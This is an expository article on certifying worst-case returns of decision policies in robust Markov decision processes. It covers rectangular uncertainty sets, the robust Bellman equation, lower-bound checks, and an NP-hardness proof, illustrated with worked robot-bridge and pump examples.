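# Certifying the worst-case performance of an AI policy over a bounded family of environments

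## What does it mean to certify a policy over a family of environments?

A worst-case certificate is a proved lower bound on how well a decision rule performs in every environment in a stated family. Such bounds matter when someone must commit to a controller, a treatment plan or a robot's program before knowing exactly how the world will respond. Standard planning methods compute the best rule for a single model of the environment. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observed that the best decisions can be very sensitive to the model's probabilities, and that estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. A certificate covers a whole set of models, including the least favourable one. Operations researchers, control engineers and computer scientists in formal verification (the field that proves properties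 of programs and systems) have built methods for computing such bounds. For systems with discrete states, most of this work is called robust Markov decision processes.

### Environments, policies and returns

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a decision-maker who acts in steps. At each step the system is in one of a list of states, the decision-maker picks an action, the system moves at random to a next state, and the decision-maker receives a reward. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The transition kernel, P, is the table of these probabilities, with one row for every pair of state and action. If the states, actions and rewards are fixed and only the probabilities are in doubt, an environment is one such kernel.

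A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. A stationary policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy can also use everything that has happened so far. This lets it gather evidence about which environment it is in.

To compare policies one needs a single number. The usual choice adds up the rewards and gives later ones less weight: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. The expected return is the average of this sum over all the chance events along the way:

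R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

In another reading of the discount factor γ, the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ and yields no further reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces this reading to the 1950s. For one known kernel and a stationary policy, computing the policy's value is routine. The value of each state equals the expected reward from the next move plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and a computer solves them together.

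### A robot and two bridges

A robot has to cross bridge A and then bridge B. It gets across A with probability p and across B with probability 1 − p, because the same wind helps on one bridge and hinders on the other. The wind stays constant for the whole trip. Nobody knows exactly how strong it is, only that p lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The return is 1 if both crossings succeed and 0 otherwise. The task ends after two moves, so discounting is unnecessary, and the policy is just to keep crossing. The kernel has two rows that matter:

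| Robot is at | Moves on to bridge B | Reaches the far side | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge A | p | 0 | 1 − p |
| Bridge B | 0 | 1 − p | p |

For any p, the expected return is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.21 at p = 0.3 or 0.7.

The uncertainty set is the family of kernels that the true environment might be, here one kernel for each p in [0.2, 0.8]. The worst-case value of a policy is its lowest expected return over that set:

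worst-case value of π = min of R(π, P) over all P in the uncertainty set

The robot's worst-case performance is 0.16, which occurs at both ends of the range. Bridge A is the hard one at p = 0.2, and bridge B is the hard one at p = 0.8. Grand-Clément shows that a worst environment always exists when the set is compact, which for a set of kernels means that it includes its boundary. If p could get arbitrarily close to 0.2 and 0.8 without reaching them, 0.16 would still be the best possible lower bound, but no environment in the set would attain it.

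A certificate is a lower bound on this value together with a proof that someone else can check. For the bridges one line of algebra is enough:

p(1 − p) = 0.16 + (p − 0.2)(0.8 − p)

Neither bracket is negative for any p in the range, so the return is always at least 0.16. A reader can confirm the identity by multiplying it out, without repeating the search that produced it. A bound of 0.1 would also be valid but conservative, meaning lower than the true worst-case value.

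Within any one environment, chance decides whether the robot falls, and the figure of 0.16 is an expected return that averages over that chance. In the worst wind about five robots in six still fall, and the certificate does not protect an individual trip. The figure does not average across environments, because the uncertainty set has no probabilities attached to its members. The average return would be higher, at 0.22, under the extra assumption that every p in the range is equally likely. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, takes two terms from decision analysis for this distinction, using "uncertainty" for random events with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for cases where the probabilities themselves are unknown. Most later authors nevertheless use the term "uncertainty set".

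### Evaluating a policy and finding the best one

Computing the worst-case value of an existing policy is a different task from searching for the policy with the highest worst-case value. The literature on robust MDPs mostly addresses the search. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) calls these the "policy evaluation" and "policy improvement" problems, respectively.

Suppose the robot could instead use a ford downstream, which gets it past both bridges with probability 0.2 in any wind. The bridge-crossing policy still has a worst case of 0.16, so the search would select the ford, even though the bridges are the better route in a moderate wind.

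Certification proper is the evaluation task. Whether the policy was written by hand, produced by a planner or learned in training doesn't affect the validity of the bound. If the search for a policy stops too early, it returns a worse policy than it could have, but a correct evaluation of that policy still produces a true guarantee, whereas a mistake in the evaluation leaves no guarantee.

Evaluating a policy is easy for a single known kernel, but finding its worst-case return over a set of kernels can be very hard. Grand-Clément proves that for general sets, even convex ones, deciding whether a policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The policy in the proof has no choices to make, so the difficulty comes entirely from the set. Certification is still possible in many such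 cases because a certificate need not be exact. A bound that holds for every environment in a larger, more convenient set containing the original also holds for the original, though it may be lower than the policy's true worst-case return.

### Why testing gives a bound on the wrong side

Instead of proving a bound, one can test the policy in many environments from the set and report the worst result. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case value, because that value is the minimum over the whole set and the return in any one member is at least as high. Iyengar writes that a policy's value under any single kernel lies between its robust value, the lowest over the set, and its "optimistic" value, the highest.

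A tester who tries the robot at p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 might report the lowest return, 0.21, as the worst case, which overstates the true worst case of 0.16 by nearly a third. More tests can only lower the estimate towards 0.16, and the tester can't tell from the results when it has got there. Random sampling does not help much. If the tester draws p uniformly from the range, only about 6% of draws give a return below 0.17, so ten draws will miss that region more often than not. With five pairs of bridges, each pair under its own independent wind, roughly one draw in 1.6 million puts all five pairs that close to their worst at once.

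In this example, testing the two ends of the range is enough to find the worst case, because the return rises to a single peak and then falls as p increases. In general, the return contains products of many transition probabilities and can have any number of dips. Grand-Clément gives an exercise with a small MDP in which the worst environment can lie in the interior of the set, where testing only the extremes would miss it.

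Test results are also noisy, because a tester usually estimates the expected return from repeated trials rather than computing it exactly. A hundred trips at p = 0.2 give a success rate with a standard error of nearly 0.04, so the observed rate might well be 0.12 or 0.20. The true return in any tested environment is an upper bound on the worst case, but a measured return needs an error margin before it can be used as one.

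Tests are still useful alongside a proof. A single environment with a true return of 0.15 refutes a claimed certificate of 0.16. Tests also bound how conservative a certificate is, because the true worst-case value lies between the best proved bound and the lowest return found by testing. If a proof gives 0.10 and a search finds an environment with a return of 0.16, the proved bound is at most 0.06 too low. For the robot, the algebra proves a lower bound of 0.16 and the environment p = 0.2 has a return of 0.16, so the worst-case value is exactly 0.16.

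### Three choices behind every certificate

People often picture the minimum as the move of an adversary (many papers say "nature") who sees the policy and then picks the environment that hurts it most. This picture is useful because it turns a vague question about how cautious to be into a definite one about what the adversary may do. Three choices determine what the adversary may do, and a certified number means little unless you know all three.

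The most visible choice is which environments to include in the set. If p could range over [0.1, 0.9], the robot's worst-case value would fall to 0.09, and if better wind data narrowed the range to [0.4, 0.6], it would rise to 0.24. The certificate doesn't apply outside the set. On a day when p is 0.05, the expected return is below 0.05, even though the proof of 0.16 is still correct for every p in the set. In practice, the set often consists of all kernels whose entries lie within some margin of an estimate from data. Determining how wide that margin must be is a separate statistical problem.

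A family of environments also depends on whether its unknown parameters can vary independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small model that has three unknown probabilities, two for different actions in the same state and one in another state. In the loosest set, each probability can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, regardless of the others. A tighter set requires one of the two probabilities in the shared state to be exactly twice the other. The tightest set also links the probability in the other state to these two, so a single number determines all three. The robot's two bridges are of this last kind, because the same wind determines the probabilities for both crossings. Most algorithms need the parameters to be independent between states, an assumption called rectangularity, which the robot's problem violates.

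The remaining choice is whether the adversary must pick one environment at the start and keep it (a fixed adversary) or may pick again at every step (a time-varying adversary). The proof for the robot assumed a constant wind, so the same p appears in both factors of p(1 − p). If the wind could change while the robot stood between the bridges, that product would no longer describe the return and the certificate would no longer hold. A bound proved against a time-varying adversary also covers constant environments, because that adversary may leave the environment unchanged. Iyengar remarks that in many applications the transition probabilities are constant but unknown, which makes the fixed adversary the more natural model, although the time-varying one is often easier to compute with.

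### Where the idea comes from

Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, were the first to study the problem in roughly this form. They treated it as a game against an opponent who chooses the transition probabilities, and also considered a Bayesian version that puts a prior on them. For the game, they offered variants of a standard planning algorithm. Their method for evaluating a fixed policy, as Iyengar describes it, starts from some kernel in the set and solves for the value of every state. It then switches each state to the probabilities that look worst given those values, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Iyengar objected that they had not shown that this loop converges or explained how to construct the set.

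For the next three decades, most work described the set by linear constraints on the probabilities. According to Ou and Bi's review, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), this approach was computationally heavy because it required solving linear programs at every iteration, and it tended to produce overly conservative policies.

The modern form of the subject dates from Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), who independently published robust versions of dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of its successors. Both used sets derived from statistical estimates, and Nilim and El Ghaoui found that for such sets robustness adds practically no computation. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much shorter worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimal one, even with a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.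 Iyengar identified rectangularity as the condition that makes the recursion valid.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) then showed how the difficulty depends on the shape of the set. As Suilen and colleagues summarize the results, evaluating a policy against a fixed adversary takes polynomial time when the set is convex and each state's probabilities vary independently of the other states'. The general problem is NP-hard when the uncertainty links different states, as the wind does for the robot.

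## How is the worst case computed when each state's uncertainty is independent?

When the adversary can choose each state's probabilities separately, a minimum over whole environments splits into many small minima, one for each state. Write U for the uncertainty set and U(s) for the choices it allows in state s, where a single choice fixes one row of next-state probabilities for every action available there. The set is s-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of these pieces:

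U = U(1) × U(2) × … × U(n)

Any combination of allowed choices is then also an environment in the set. The set is sa-rectangular if each U(s) is also a product of separate sets of rows, one for each action, so that the adversary can choose every row of the kernel independently. The name comes from geometry, where the range of x in a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes does not depend on y.

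A set of environments is s-rectangular if swapping one state's rows between any two of its environments always produces environments that are also in the set. The robot's bridges fail this test because combining bridge A from p = 0.2 with bridge B from p = 0.8 gives a success chance of 0.2 on both bridges, which no single wind produces. In the small model of Suilen and colleagues, the loosest set is sa-rectangular, the set that links two actions in one state is only s-rectangular, and the set that also links another state is neither.

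An uncertainty set built from margins around an estimate is rectangular if each state or state-action pair has its own margin. The simplest version is the interval MDP, which puts a lower and an upper limit on every transition probability.

### The adversary's decision problem

Suppose a pump earns 1 a day for as long as it runs. The operator's policy is to keep running it and never service it.

| Pump is | Earns today | Tomorrow |
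|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | Sound with probability 0.7 to 0.9, otherwise worn |
| Worn | 1 | Worn with probability 0.5 to 0.8, otherwise broken |
| Broken | 0 | Broken |

The two ranges are independent, so the set is rectangular. Once the policy is fixed, only the adversary has choices left to make. Grand-Clément models these choices as another MDP, the adversarial MDP, which has the same states as the original. An "action" in state s is a member of U(s), its reward is minus the policy's expected reward, and the next state is drawn from the chosen rows, averaged over the policy's action probabilities. A stationary policy for the adversary picks one member of U(s) in each state, which specifies exactly one environment in U, so an optimal adversary policy gives the worst environment for the operator.

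This translation depends on rectangularity. In an ordinary MDP, a decision-maker can combine any action in one state with any action in another, and the adversary has the same freedom only if U is a product of per-state sets.

After this translation, the standard theory of MDPs applies. An MDP always has a single policy that is optimal from every starting state, so a rectangular set contains a single environment that is the worst from every starting state. This holds even though the adversary usually has infinitely many rows to choose from, as long as the set is compact. The set does not need to be convex.

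Seen this way, the loop that Satia and Lave proposed for evaluating a fixed policy is policy iteration, a standard MDP algorithm, applied to the adversary's problem. Iyengar had found that the loop lacked a convergence proof. Grand-Clément gives one and shows that the error shrinks at least geometrically. The drawback for certification is that each round evaluates the policy in only one environment, as a test does, so any error from stopping early makes the worst case look better than it is.

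### The robust Bellman equation

Writing out the adversary's problem in terms of the original rewards gives the robust Bellman equation for a stationary policy π, where π(s,a) is the probability of taking action a in state s:

v(s) = min over P in U(s) of Σₐ π(s,a) · Σₛ′ P(a,s′) · [ r(s,a,s′) + γ·v(s′) ]

This is the ordinary equation for a state's value, with the least favourable rows in place of known ones. If the set is sa-rectangular, the minimum moves inside the sum over actions, and the adversary solves a separate problem for each action.

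In the pump example, γ = 0.9 and the broken state has value 0. The adversary makes a worn pump break as often as the range permits, so v(worn) = 1 + 0.9 · 0.5 · v(worn), which gives v(worn) = 1.818. It also makes a sound pump wear out as often as the range permits, so v(sound) = 1 + 0.9 · (0.7 · v(sound) + 0.3 · 1.818), which gives v(sound) = 4.029.

The worst rows are obvious in this example. In a larger model, they depend on the values of the successor states, which in turn depend on the worst rows elsewhere. We can handle this circular dependence by treating the right-hand side of the equation as an operator T, which takes any list v of values, one per state, and returns a new list Tv. The worst-case values are the list that T leaves unchanged.

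T is monotone, meaning that raising some entries of v never lowers an entry of Tv. Because probabilities are never negative, every candidate in the minimum rises or stays the same, and so does the minimum.

T is also a contraction, which means that it brings any two lists closer together. Every row of probabilities sums to one, so adding a constant c to every entry of v adds exactly γc to every entry of Tv. Suppose that two lists u and v differ by at most d in any state. Then u ≤ v + d in every state, and monotonicity gives Tu ≤ Tv + γd. The same argument works with u and v exchanged, so Tu and Tv differ by at most γd. It follows that T has exactly one fixed point and that applying T again and again reaches it from any starting list. This is value iteration, and its error obeys

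largest error after t rounds ≤ γᵗ × largest error at the start

If the pump's values start at zero, the sound state's value is 1, 1.9, 2.59, 3.08 and 3.41 after the first five rounds. The bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 60 rounds, and the actual error falls faster. The number of rounds needed rises sharply as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and starting values of zero, guaranteeing an error below 0.001 takes 88 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 1,146 at γ = 0.99.

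### Checking a bound without trusting the computation

Value iteration never quite arrives, and software makes mistakes. Neither fact matters much for a lower bound, because a simple inequality certifies one. If a list v satisfies

v ≤ Tv in every state,

then v(s) is a valid lower bound on the policy's worst-case return from every state s.

The proof relies on T being monotone. Applying T to both sides of v ≤ Tv therefore gives Tv ≤ T²v, and repeating this gives the chain v ≤ Tv ≤ T²v ≤ T³v ≤ …. The chain converges to the worst-case values, so v is at most the worst-case value in every state. Grand-Clément states the slightly stronger result that the worst-case values are the largest list that passes the check.

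We can also read v(s) as a claimed minimum for the expected total discounted reward starting from state s. The inequality requires that, in every allowed environment, today's expected reward plus the discounted expected claim for tomorrow is at least today's claim. Applying this over n days shows that the expected discounted rewards from those days, plus γⁿ times the expected claim for day n, are at least the original claim. The γⁿ term vanishes as n grows, so the expected discounted rewards alone must be at least v(s). Control engineers use a similar one-step inequality, with a Lyapunov function, for systems with continuous states.

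For the pump, take the round numbers 4 for sound, 1.8 for worn and 0 for broken. The check is

- sound: 1 + 0.9 · (0.7 · 4 + 0.3 · 1.8) = 4.006, which is at least 4
- worn: 1 + 0.9 · (0.5 · 1.8 + 0.5 · 0) = 1.81, which is at least 1.8
- broken: 0, which is at least 0

So the pump's expected discounted earnings are at least 4 if it starts in sound condition, whatever the probabilities are within their ranges. The true worst case is 4.029, but we can accept the bound without knowing that. The bound holds whether the numbers 4 and 1.8 came from an algorithm, a neural network or a guess.

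Early stopping is safe if the iteration starts low enough. If r is the smallest possible reward, the iteration can start with r/(1 − γ) in every state, which is the discounted total from receiving r forever. This list passes the check. If a list passes, the next one does too, because T is monotone and applying it preserves the inequality. Every round therefore gives a valid certificate, and later rounds never lower it. When all rewards are non-negative, starting from zero also works.

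A list from another source may fail the check by a small amount, often because of rounding. If no state falls short by more than δ, subtracting δ/(1 − γ) from every entry repairs the list. For instance, claiming 4.1 for the sound pump fails by 0.031, since the right-hand side is 4.069. Lowering all three claims by 0.31 gives 3.79, 1.49 and −0.31, which pass. The reduction needed for a given shortfall grows as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.01 requires lowering every entry by a full point.

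The check also covers sets that are not rectangular. If uncertainty is linked across states, as on the bridges, the check certifies the policy over the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. The resulting bound is valid but may be conservative.

One can also search for the best certificate directly. Grand-Clément shows that maximizing the sum of the entries of v subject to v ≤ Tv is a convex optimization problem whose unique solution is the list of worst-case values. Any v that satisfies the constraint is already a certificate, so an optimizer that stops early at such a v still produces a usable one.

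### The inner minimum for interval probabilities

Each application of T requires a minimum over rows in every state, and this inner problem determines how expensive the method is. For intervals, sorting solves it. Suppose an action leads to three successors, with these values and limits:

| Successor's value | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
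| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The calculation starts with every probability at its lower limit. These limits sum to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. The first 0.3 goes to the worst successor, with value 0, and brings it to its upper limit. The remaining 0.1 goes to the successor with value 4, and the best successor stays at its lower limit. The worst-case expected value is 0.3 · 10 + 0.3 · 4 + 0.4 · 0 = 4.2. Distributing the 0.4 in the opposite order gives the best case, 7.2.

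No other allowed row gives a lower value, because it would have to move probability from a better successor to a worse one, and whenever a successor is above its lower limit, every worse successor is already at its upper limit. A checker can confirm the value without repeating the procedure. Since p₁, p₂ and p₃ sum to one, the expected value 10p₁ + 4p₂ equals 4 + 6p₁ − 4p₃. The limits require p₁ to be at least 0.3 and p₃ to be at most 0.4, so the value is at least 4 + 1.8 − 1.6 = 4.2. This is a case of linear programming duality, which gives a similar short proof for any set described by linear constraints. Such proofs matter for certification because the test v ≤ Tv contains a minimum, and a solver that misses the worst row would overestimate Tv.

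The order of the successors depends only on their current values, so one sort per round is enough for every state and action in the model. Uncertainty sets of other shapes need other methods. Suppose the set contains every row whose L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between entries) from an estimate is at most 0.2. The adversary can then shift 0.1 of probability, and does best to move it from the best successor to the worst. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) shows that the inner problem takes polynomial time for sets given by linear inequalities or a list of corner points, and for balls in the usual distance measures.

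### From evaluating a policy to choosing one

To search for the policy with the highest worst-case value, the operator's choice goes in front of the adversary's. For an sa-rectangular set the equation becomes

v(s) = max over actions a of min over rows P in U(s,a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) · [ r(s,a,s′) + γ·v(s′) ]

The new operator is again a monotone contraction, and value iteration converges at the same rate. Suppose the pump's operator can now service it when it is worn. Service earns nothing that day and makes the pump sound again with probability between 0.6 and 0.9; otherwise the pump stays worn. Servicing whenever the pump is worn raises the worst-case value of a sound pump from 4.03 to 7.03. The search returns this policy because servicing a worn pump is worth 5.93, while running it would be worth 3.67.

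A search that starts low also produces a certificate. If the current list v passes the check for the new operator, v is a certificate for the policy that picks the maximizing action in each state, because the two operators give the same result on v for that policy.

Grand-Clément proves that for compact sa-rectangular sets some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, even among policies that randomize or use the whole history. The adversary's worst transition row for each action doesn't depend on how often the policy takes that action, so each action has a fixed worst-case value. Randomizing over actions gives an average of these values, which can't exceed the largest of them.

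This reasoning fails when the rows for different actions in the same state are linked. Suilen and colleagues give an example with one choice between two actions. Action a yields 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, action b yields 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise, and x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the policy always takes a, the adversary sets x = 0.9 and the expected reward is 55. Always taking b also gives 55 in the worst case, at x = 0.1. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives 75 for every x, because any change in x that lowers one action's expected reward raises the other's by the same amount. The coin toss helps only if the adversary must choose x before seeing the action. An adversary who sees the action first can choose a different x for each action, which in effect makes the set sa-rectangular and reduces the expected reward to 55.

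Grand-Clément has a two-state example in which the right odds are less obvious. The discount factor is 1/2, and the goal state pays 1 per step forever, so it is worth 2 on arrival. From the starting state, action a₁ reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise stays put. Action a₂ reaches it with probability 1 − p and earns an extra 1 for the move. The adversary picks p anywhere in [0, 1]. If the policy takes a₁ with probability x, the value of the starting state is

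v = 2 · [ xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p) ] / [ 1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) ]

For a fixed x, this ratio of two linear functions of p is lowest at an end of the range. At p = 0 it equals 4(1 − x)/(2 − x), and at p = 1 it equals 2x/(1 + x). Raising x lowers the first value and raises the second, so the best policy makes them equal. This gives x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.732, with a guaranteed value of 0.845. Either deterministic policy has a guaranteed value of 0, because the adversary can keep it in the starting state forever.

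The inputs are simple fractions or whole numbers, but the optimal probability is irrational, so a solver that works with fractions can't return the exact optimum. This hardly matters for certification, because the rounded policy x = 0.73 has a worst-case value of 0.844, and that figure is just as trustworthy as the optimum would be. Even in larger problems, a policy never needs to mix more than two actions in a state governed by one unknown parameter, as the state here is.

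For s-rectangular sets, a stationary policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if the set is also convex. Grand-Clément shows why, using a system that enters either a good or a bad state every second step. There are two actions and only two possible environments, one in which a₁ leads to the good state and one in which a₂ does. The best stationary policy picks between the actions with equal probability every time and gets 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A policy with memory does this only once, sees which environment it is in, and chooses correctly from then on, for a guaranteed 4.29. If the set is made convex by adding every intermediate probability, the adversary can choose an environment in which both actions lead to the good state half the time. Memory then no longer helps, because there is nothing to learn. Evaluating a given stationary policy doesn't require convexity, since the inner minimum of a linear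 function is the same with or without the intermediate points.

### Cost and software

One round of ordinary value iteration takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or fewer if each action has few successors. The robust version must also compute the inner minimum. Early implementations often solved each inner problem with a general linear programming solver, which was slow. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives specialized methods for sets based on L1 distance, both sa- and s-rectangular. With these methods, a robust update takes nearly linear time, close to the time for an ordinary update. In the paper's experiments, the whole approach ran many orders of magnitude faster than value iteration with a linear programming solver.

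Formal verification usually uses model checkers, programs that compute probabilities and expected rewards from a description of a system. Suilen and colleagues name PRISM and Storm as the two that implement robust dynamic programming, and consider tool support more mature in formal verification than in AI. However, verification problems, such as computing the probability of ever reaching a bad state or the total cost of finishing a task, often have no discount factor. Without one, T is not guaranteed to be a contraction.

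Without discounting, a false lower bound can satisfy v ≤ Tv. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a model in which the agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or leave and collect a reward of 1. The true value is 1, but v = 5 also satisfies v = Tv, because waiting leads back to the same state, which is already assigned 5. They fix this by merging each region where the agent can stay forever without reward into a single state and removing the moves that stay inside it. The equation then has a unique solution. The merging works if the adversary can change how likely each successor is but not which successors are possible.

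Deciding when to stop iterating is also harder without a discount factor, because the size of the last change no longer limits the remaining error. With γ = 0.99, by contrast, a final change of 0.001 leaves an error of at most 0.1. An undiscounted iteration that starts at zero and increases stays below the true value, so stopping early gives a conservative estimate of a reward but understates a failure probability. Meggendorfer and colleagues report that PRISM, which supports total rewards for interval models, and IntervalMDP.jl, a package built for parallel computation, both used stopping rules that give no guarantee on the result. Their own algorithm maintains a lower and an upper bound for every state and stops when the two are close enough.

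They also use much less memory than an earlier approach, which wrote the problem out as a game between the agent and the environment, with a separate move for each corner of each uncertainty set. Interval constraints alone can produce exponentially many corners. Meggendorfer and colleagues solve the inner minimum directly, without building that game. Their Java prototype solves robust MDPs with a million states in under a minute on a computer with an AMD Ryzen 5 processor and 16 GB of memory, and outperforms existing tools by several orders of magnitude. The test models included standard verification benchmarks with added intervals or distance balls.

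Even a simple description of the world can produce a long list of states. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million combinations, and each further variable doubles the number.

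## What goes wrong when one unknown parameter governs several states?

The robust Bellman equation takes its minimum one state at a time, so it can't enforce a rule that connects two states. Many real uncertainties come with such a rule. For example, the same wind blows on both of the robot's bridges, and a single friction coefficient may govern every patch of floor a robot drives over. If we apply the equation to such a family anyway, it gives the worst case for a larger family.

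### The rectangular hull

The larger family is the rectangular hull of the uncertainty set U. For each state s, let U(s) be the set of all choices of rows that occur at s in at least one member of U. The hull is the product U(1) × … × U(n), which contains every combination formed by taking the rows for each state from any member of U. It is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains U, and it equals U only if U is already s-rectangular.

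In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) call the hull the "s-rectangular extension". They prove that the robust Bellman equation gives the worst-case value over the hull, whatever the shape of U. The minimum in state s involves only the rows available in s, which are the same for U and its hull.

For the robot, let p be the chance of crossing bridge A and 1 − q the chance of crossing bridge B. A constant wind means p = q, so the original family is the diagonal of a square, and the hull is the whole square, with p and q each anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Dynamic programming works backwards from the far side:

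- at bridge B, the lowest chance of success is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2
- at bridge A, the lowest value is 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04

The worst case in a constant wind is 0.16, four times the figure of 0.04. The lower figure assumes p = 0.2 on bridge A and q = 0.8 on bridge B, so the wind would have to change while the robot was between the bridges.

The gap grows with the length of the task. With five pairs of bridges in a row, each pair under its own constant wind, the true worst case is 0.16⁵, or about 1 in 9,500, while the hull gives 0.04⁵, or about 1 in 9.8 million.

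A small change in how the uncertainty set is defined can also link states. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) contrasts two sets built around an estimated kernel. The first allows each entry to be off by at most ε and is rectangular. The second limits the sum of the errors across all states to ε, so an error in one state leaves less room for errors in others. The hull of the second set allows each state a total error of ε, so in a model with 100 states the adversary can introduce up to 100 times the total error the analyst meant to allow.

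The sa-rectangular hull also drops the links between actions in the same state. It is at least as large as the s-rectangular hull, so its bound is never higher. In the example from Suilen and colleagues where one unknown x governs two actions, the coin-tossing policy has a guarantee of 75 over the s-rectangular hull but only 55 over the sa-rectangular one.

### Which way the error goes

Because the hull contains all of U, ignoring a link gives a valid but conservative certificate for a fixed policy. The robot's expected return is at least 0.04 in any constant wind.

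A conservative bound can still lead to a poor choice between policies. Suppose the ford downstream works with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2. In a constant wind the bridges are safer, with a worst case of 0.16. But the hull's bounds are 0.04 for the bridges and 0.1 for the ford, so an operator who relies on them sends the robot to the ford. The guarantee of 0.1 is correct, but the bridges would have guaranteed 0.16.

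The opposite mistake, assuming a link that doesn't exist, is more serious. Suppose the bridges are in different valleys and the winds can differ. A family with a single p then omits most of the possible environments, and the proof of 0.16 doesn't cover them. On a day with p = 0.2 at one bridge and q = 0.8 at the other, the expected return is 0.04. An analyst who doesn't know whether two parameters move together can treat them as independent and accept a weaker bound. Treating them as linked requires evidence, because the certificate depends on that assumption.

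### No single policy is best from every start

When the set of environments is compact, convex and s-rectangular, one policy has the highest worst-case value from every starting state and every random mixture of starting states. Grand-Clément shows with a small example that this can fail when states share a parameter.

The decision-maker starts in state X or state Y and earns a reward for one move only. The rewards in both states depend on the same unknown p, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In X, the best action earns 1 − p on average, and the alternative always loses 1. In Y, a safe action earns 0, and a bet earns 2p − 1 on average.

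If the process always starts in Y, the adversary can set p = 0 and make the bet lose 1, so the safe action is best. Now suppose a fair coin decides the starting state. Playing safe in Y gives an expected return of ½(1 − p), which the adversary reduces to 0 by setting p = 1. If the policy instead tosses a coin in Y between the safe action and the bet, the expected return is

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

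for every p. The bet pays off when p is high, which is when X pays little, so it works as insurance.

| What the policy does in Y | Guarantee when starting in Y | Guarantee when a coin picks X or Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays safe | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between safe action and bet | −0.5 | 0.25 |

No policy is best in both columns, and memory doesn't help because only the first move matters. Grand-Clément proves that this problem is general. In a model with at least two states and two actions, if a compact convex uncertainty set is not s-rectangular, then for some rewards and discount factor no policy is optimal from every starting distribution.

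The example also shows why listing one worst-case value per state is no longer enough. The coin-tossing policy has a worst-case value of 0 from X, at p = 1, and −0.5 from Y, at p = 0. Their average, −0.25, is the bound from the hull. The true guarantee is 0.25, because p can't be 0 and 1 at once. A certificate for a linked family therefore has to state the starting distribution it applies to.

### Why evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard

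In general, no fast algorithm can replace a conservative bound with the exact value unless P = NP. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting an argument by Joel Goh and coauthors, which starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. This standard NP-complete problem is to decide whether, given n towns and some one-way roads between them, there is a tour that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start.

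Any such map becomes a policy evaluation problem as follows:

- Each town is a state. There is only one action, so the policy has nothing to decide.
- The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities out of each town must sum to one, and so must the probabilities into each town.
- The process starts in town 1. It earns 1 whenever it is in town 1 and 0 everywhere else.

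The requirement on incoming probabilities links the states, because the roads into a town start in different towns. The set is otherwise convenient, since it is compact and convex and a few linear constraints describe it.

The adversary wants to keep the process away from town 1 for as long as possible. If a tour exists, the adversary can make the process follow it with certainty. The process then returns every n steps, and its discounted return is

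1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ)

No environment in the set gives a lower return. Let τ be the number of steps until the process is next in town 1. Because of the requirement on incoming probabilities, the process spends equal shares of its time, in the long run, in all the towns it keeps visiting. The average of τ, written E[τ], is therefore the number of those towns, which is at most n. The process starts afresh at each visit to town 1, so its return is 1/(1 − E[γ^τ]). Since γ^τ is a convex function of τ, E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^E[τ] ≥ γⁿ by Jensen's inequality, and the return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ).

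The return can equal 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if τ is exactly n every time, since any variation in τ would raise the average of γ^τ. The process could still move at random between visits without following any one tour. By Birkhoff's theorem, any table of probabilities whose rows and columns all sum to one is a weighted average of tables without randomness, in which every town has exactly one road in and one road out in use. Each of these tables divides the towns into loops. If the loop through town 1 were shorter than n in any of them, the process would follow that loop with positive probability and return early. So each loop through town 1 covers all n towns and is therefore a tour.

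The worst-case return is therefore at most 1/(1 − γⁿ) if and only if the map has a tour. With four towns and γ = 0.9, this threshold is 2.91. If the roads only connect the towns in two separate pairs, there is no tour, and the process comes back to town 1 every second step, which gives a return of 5.26. An algorithm that could always compute the policy's worst-case return quickly could also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

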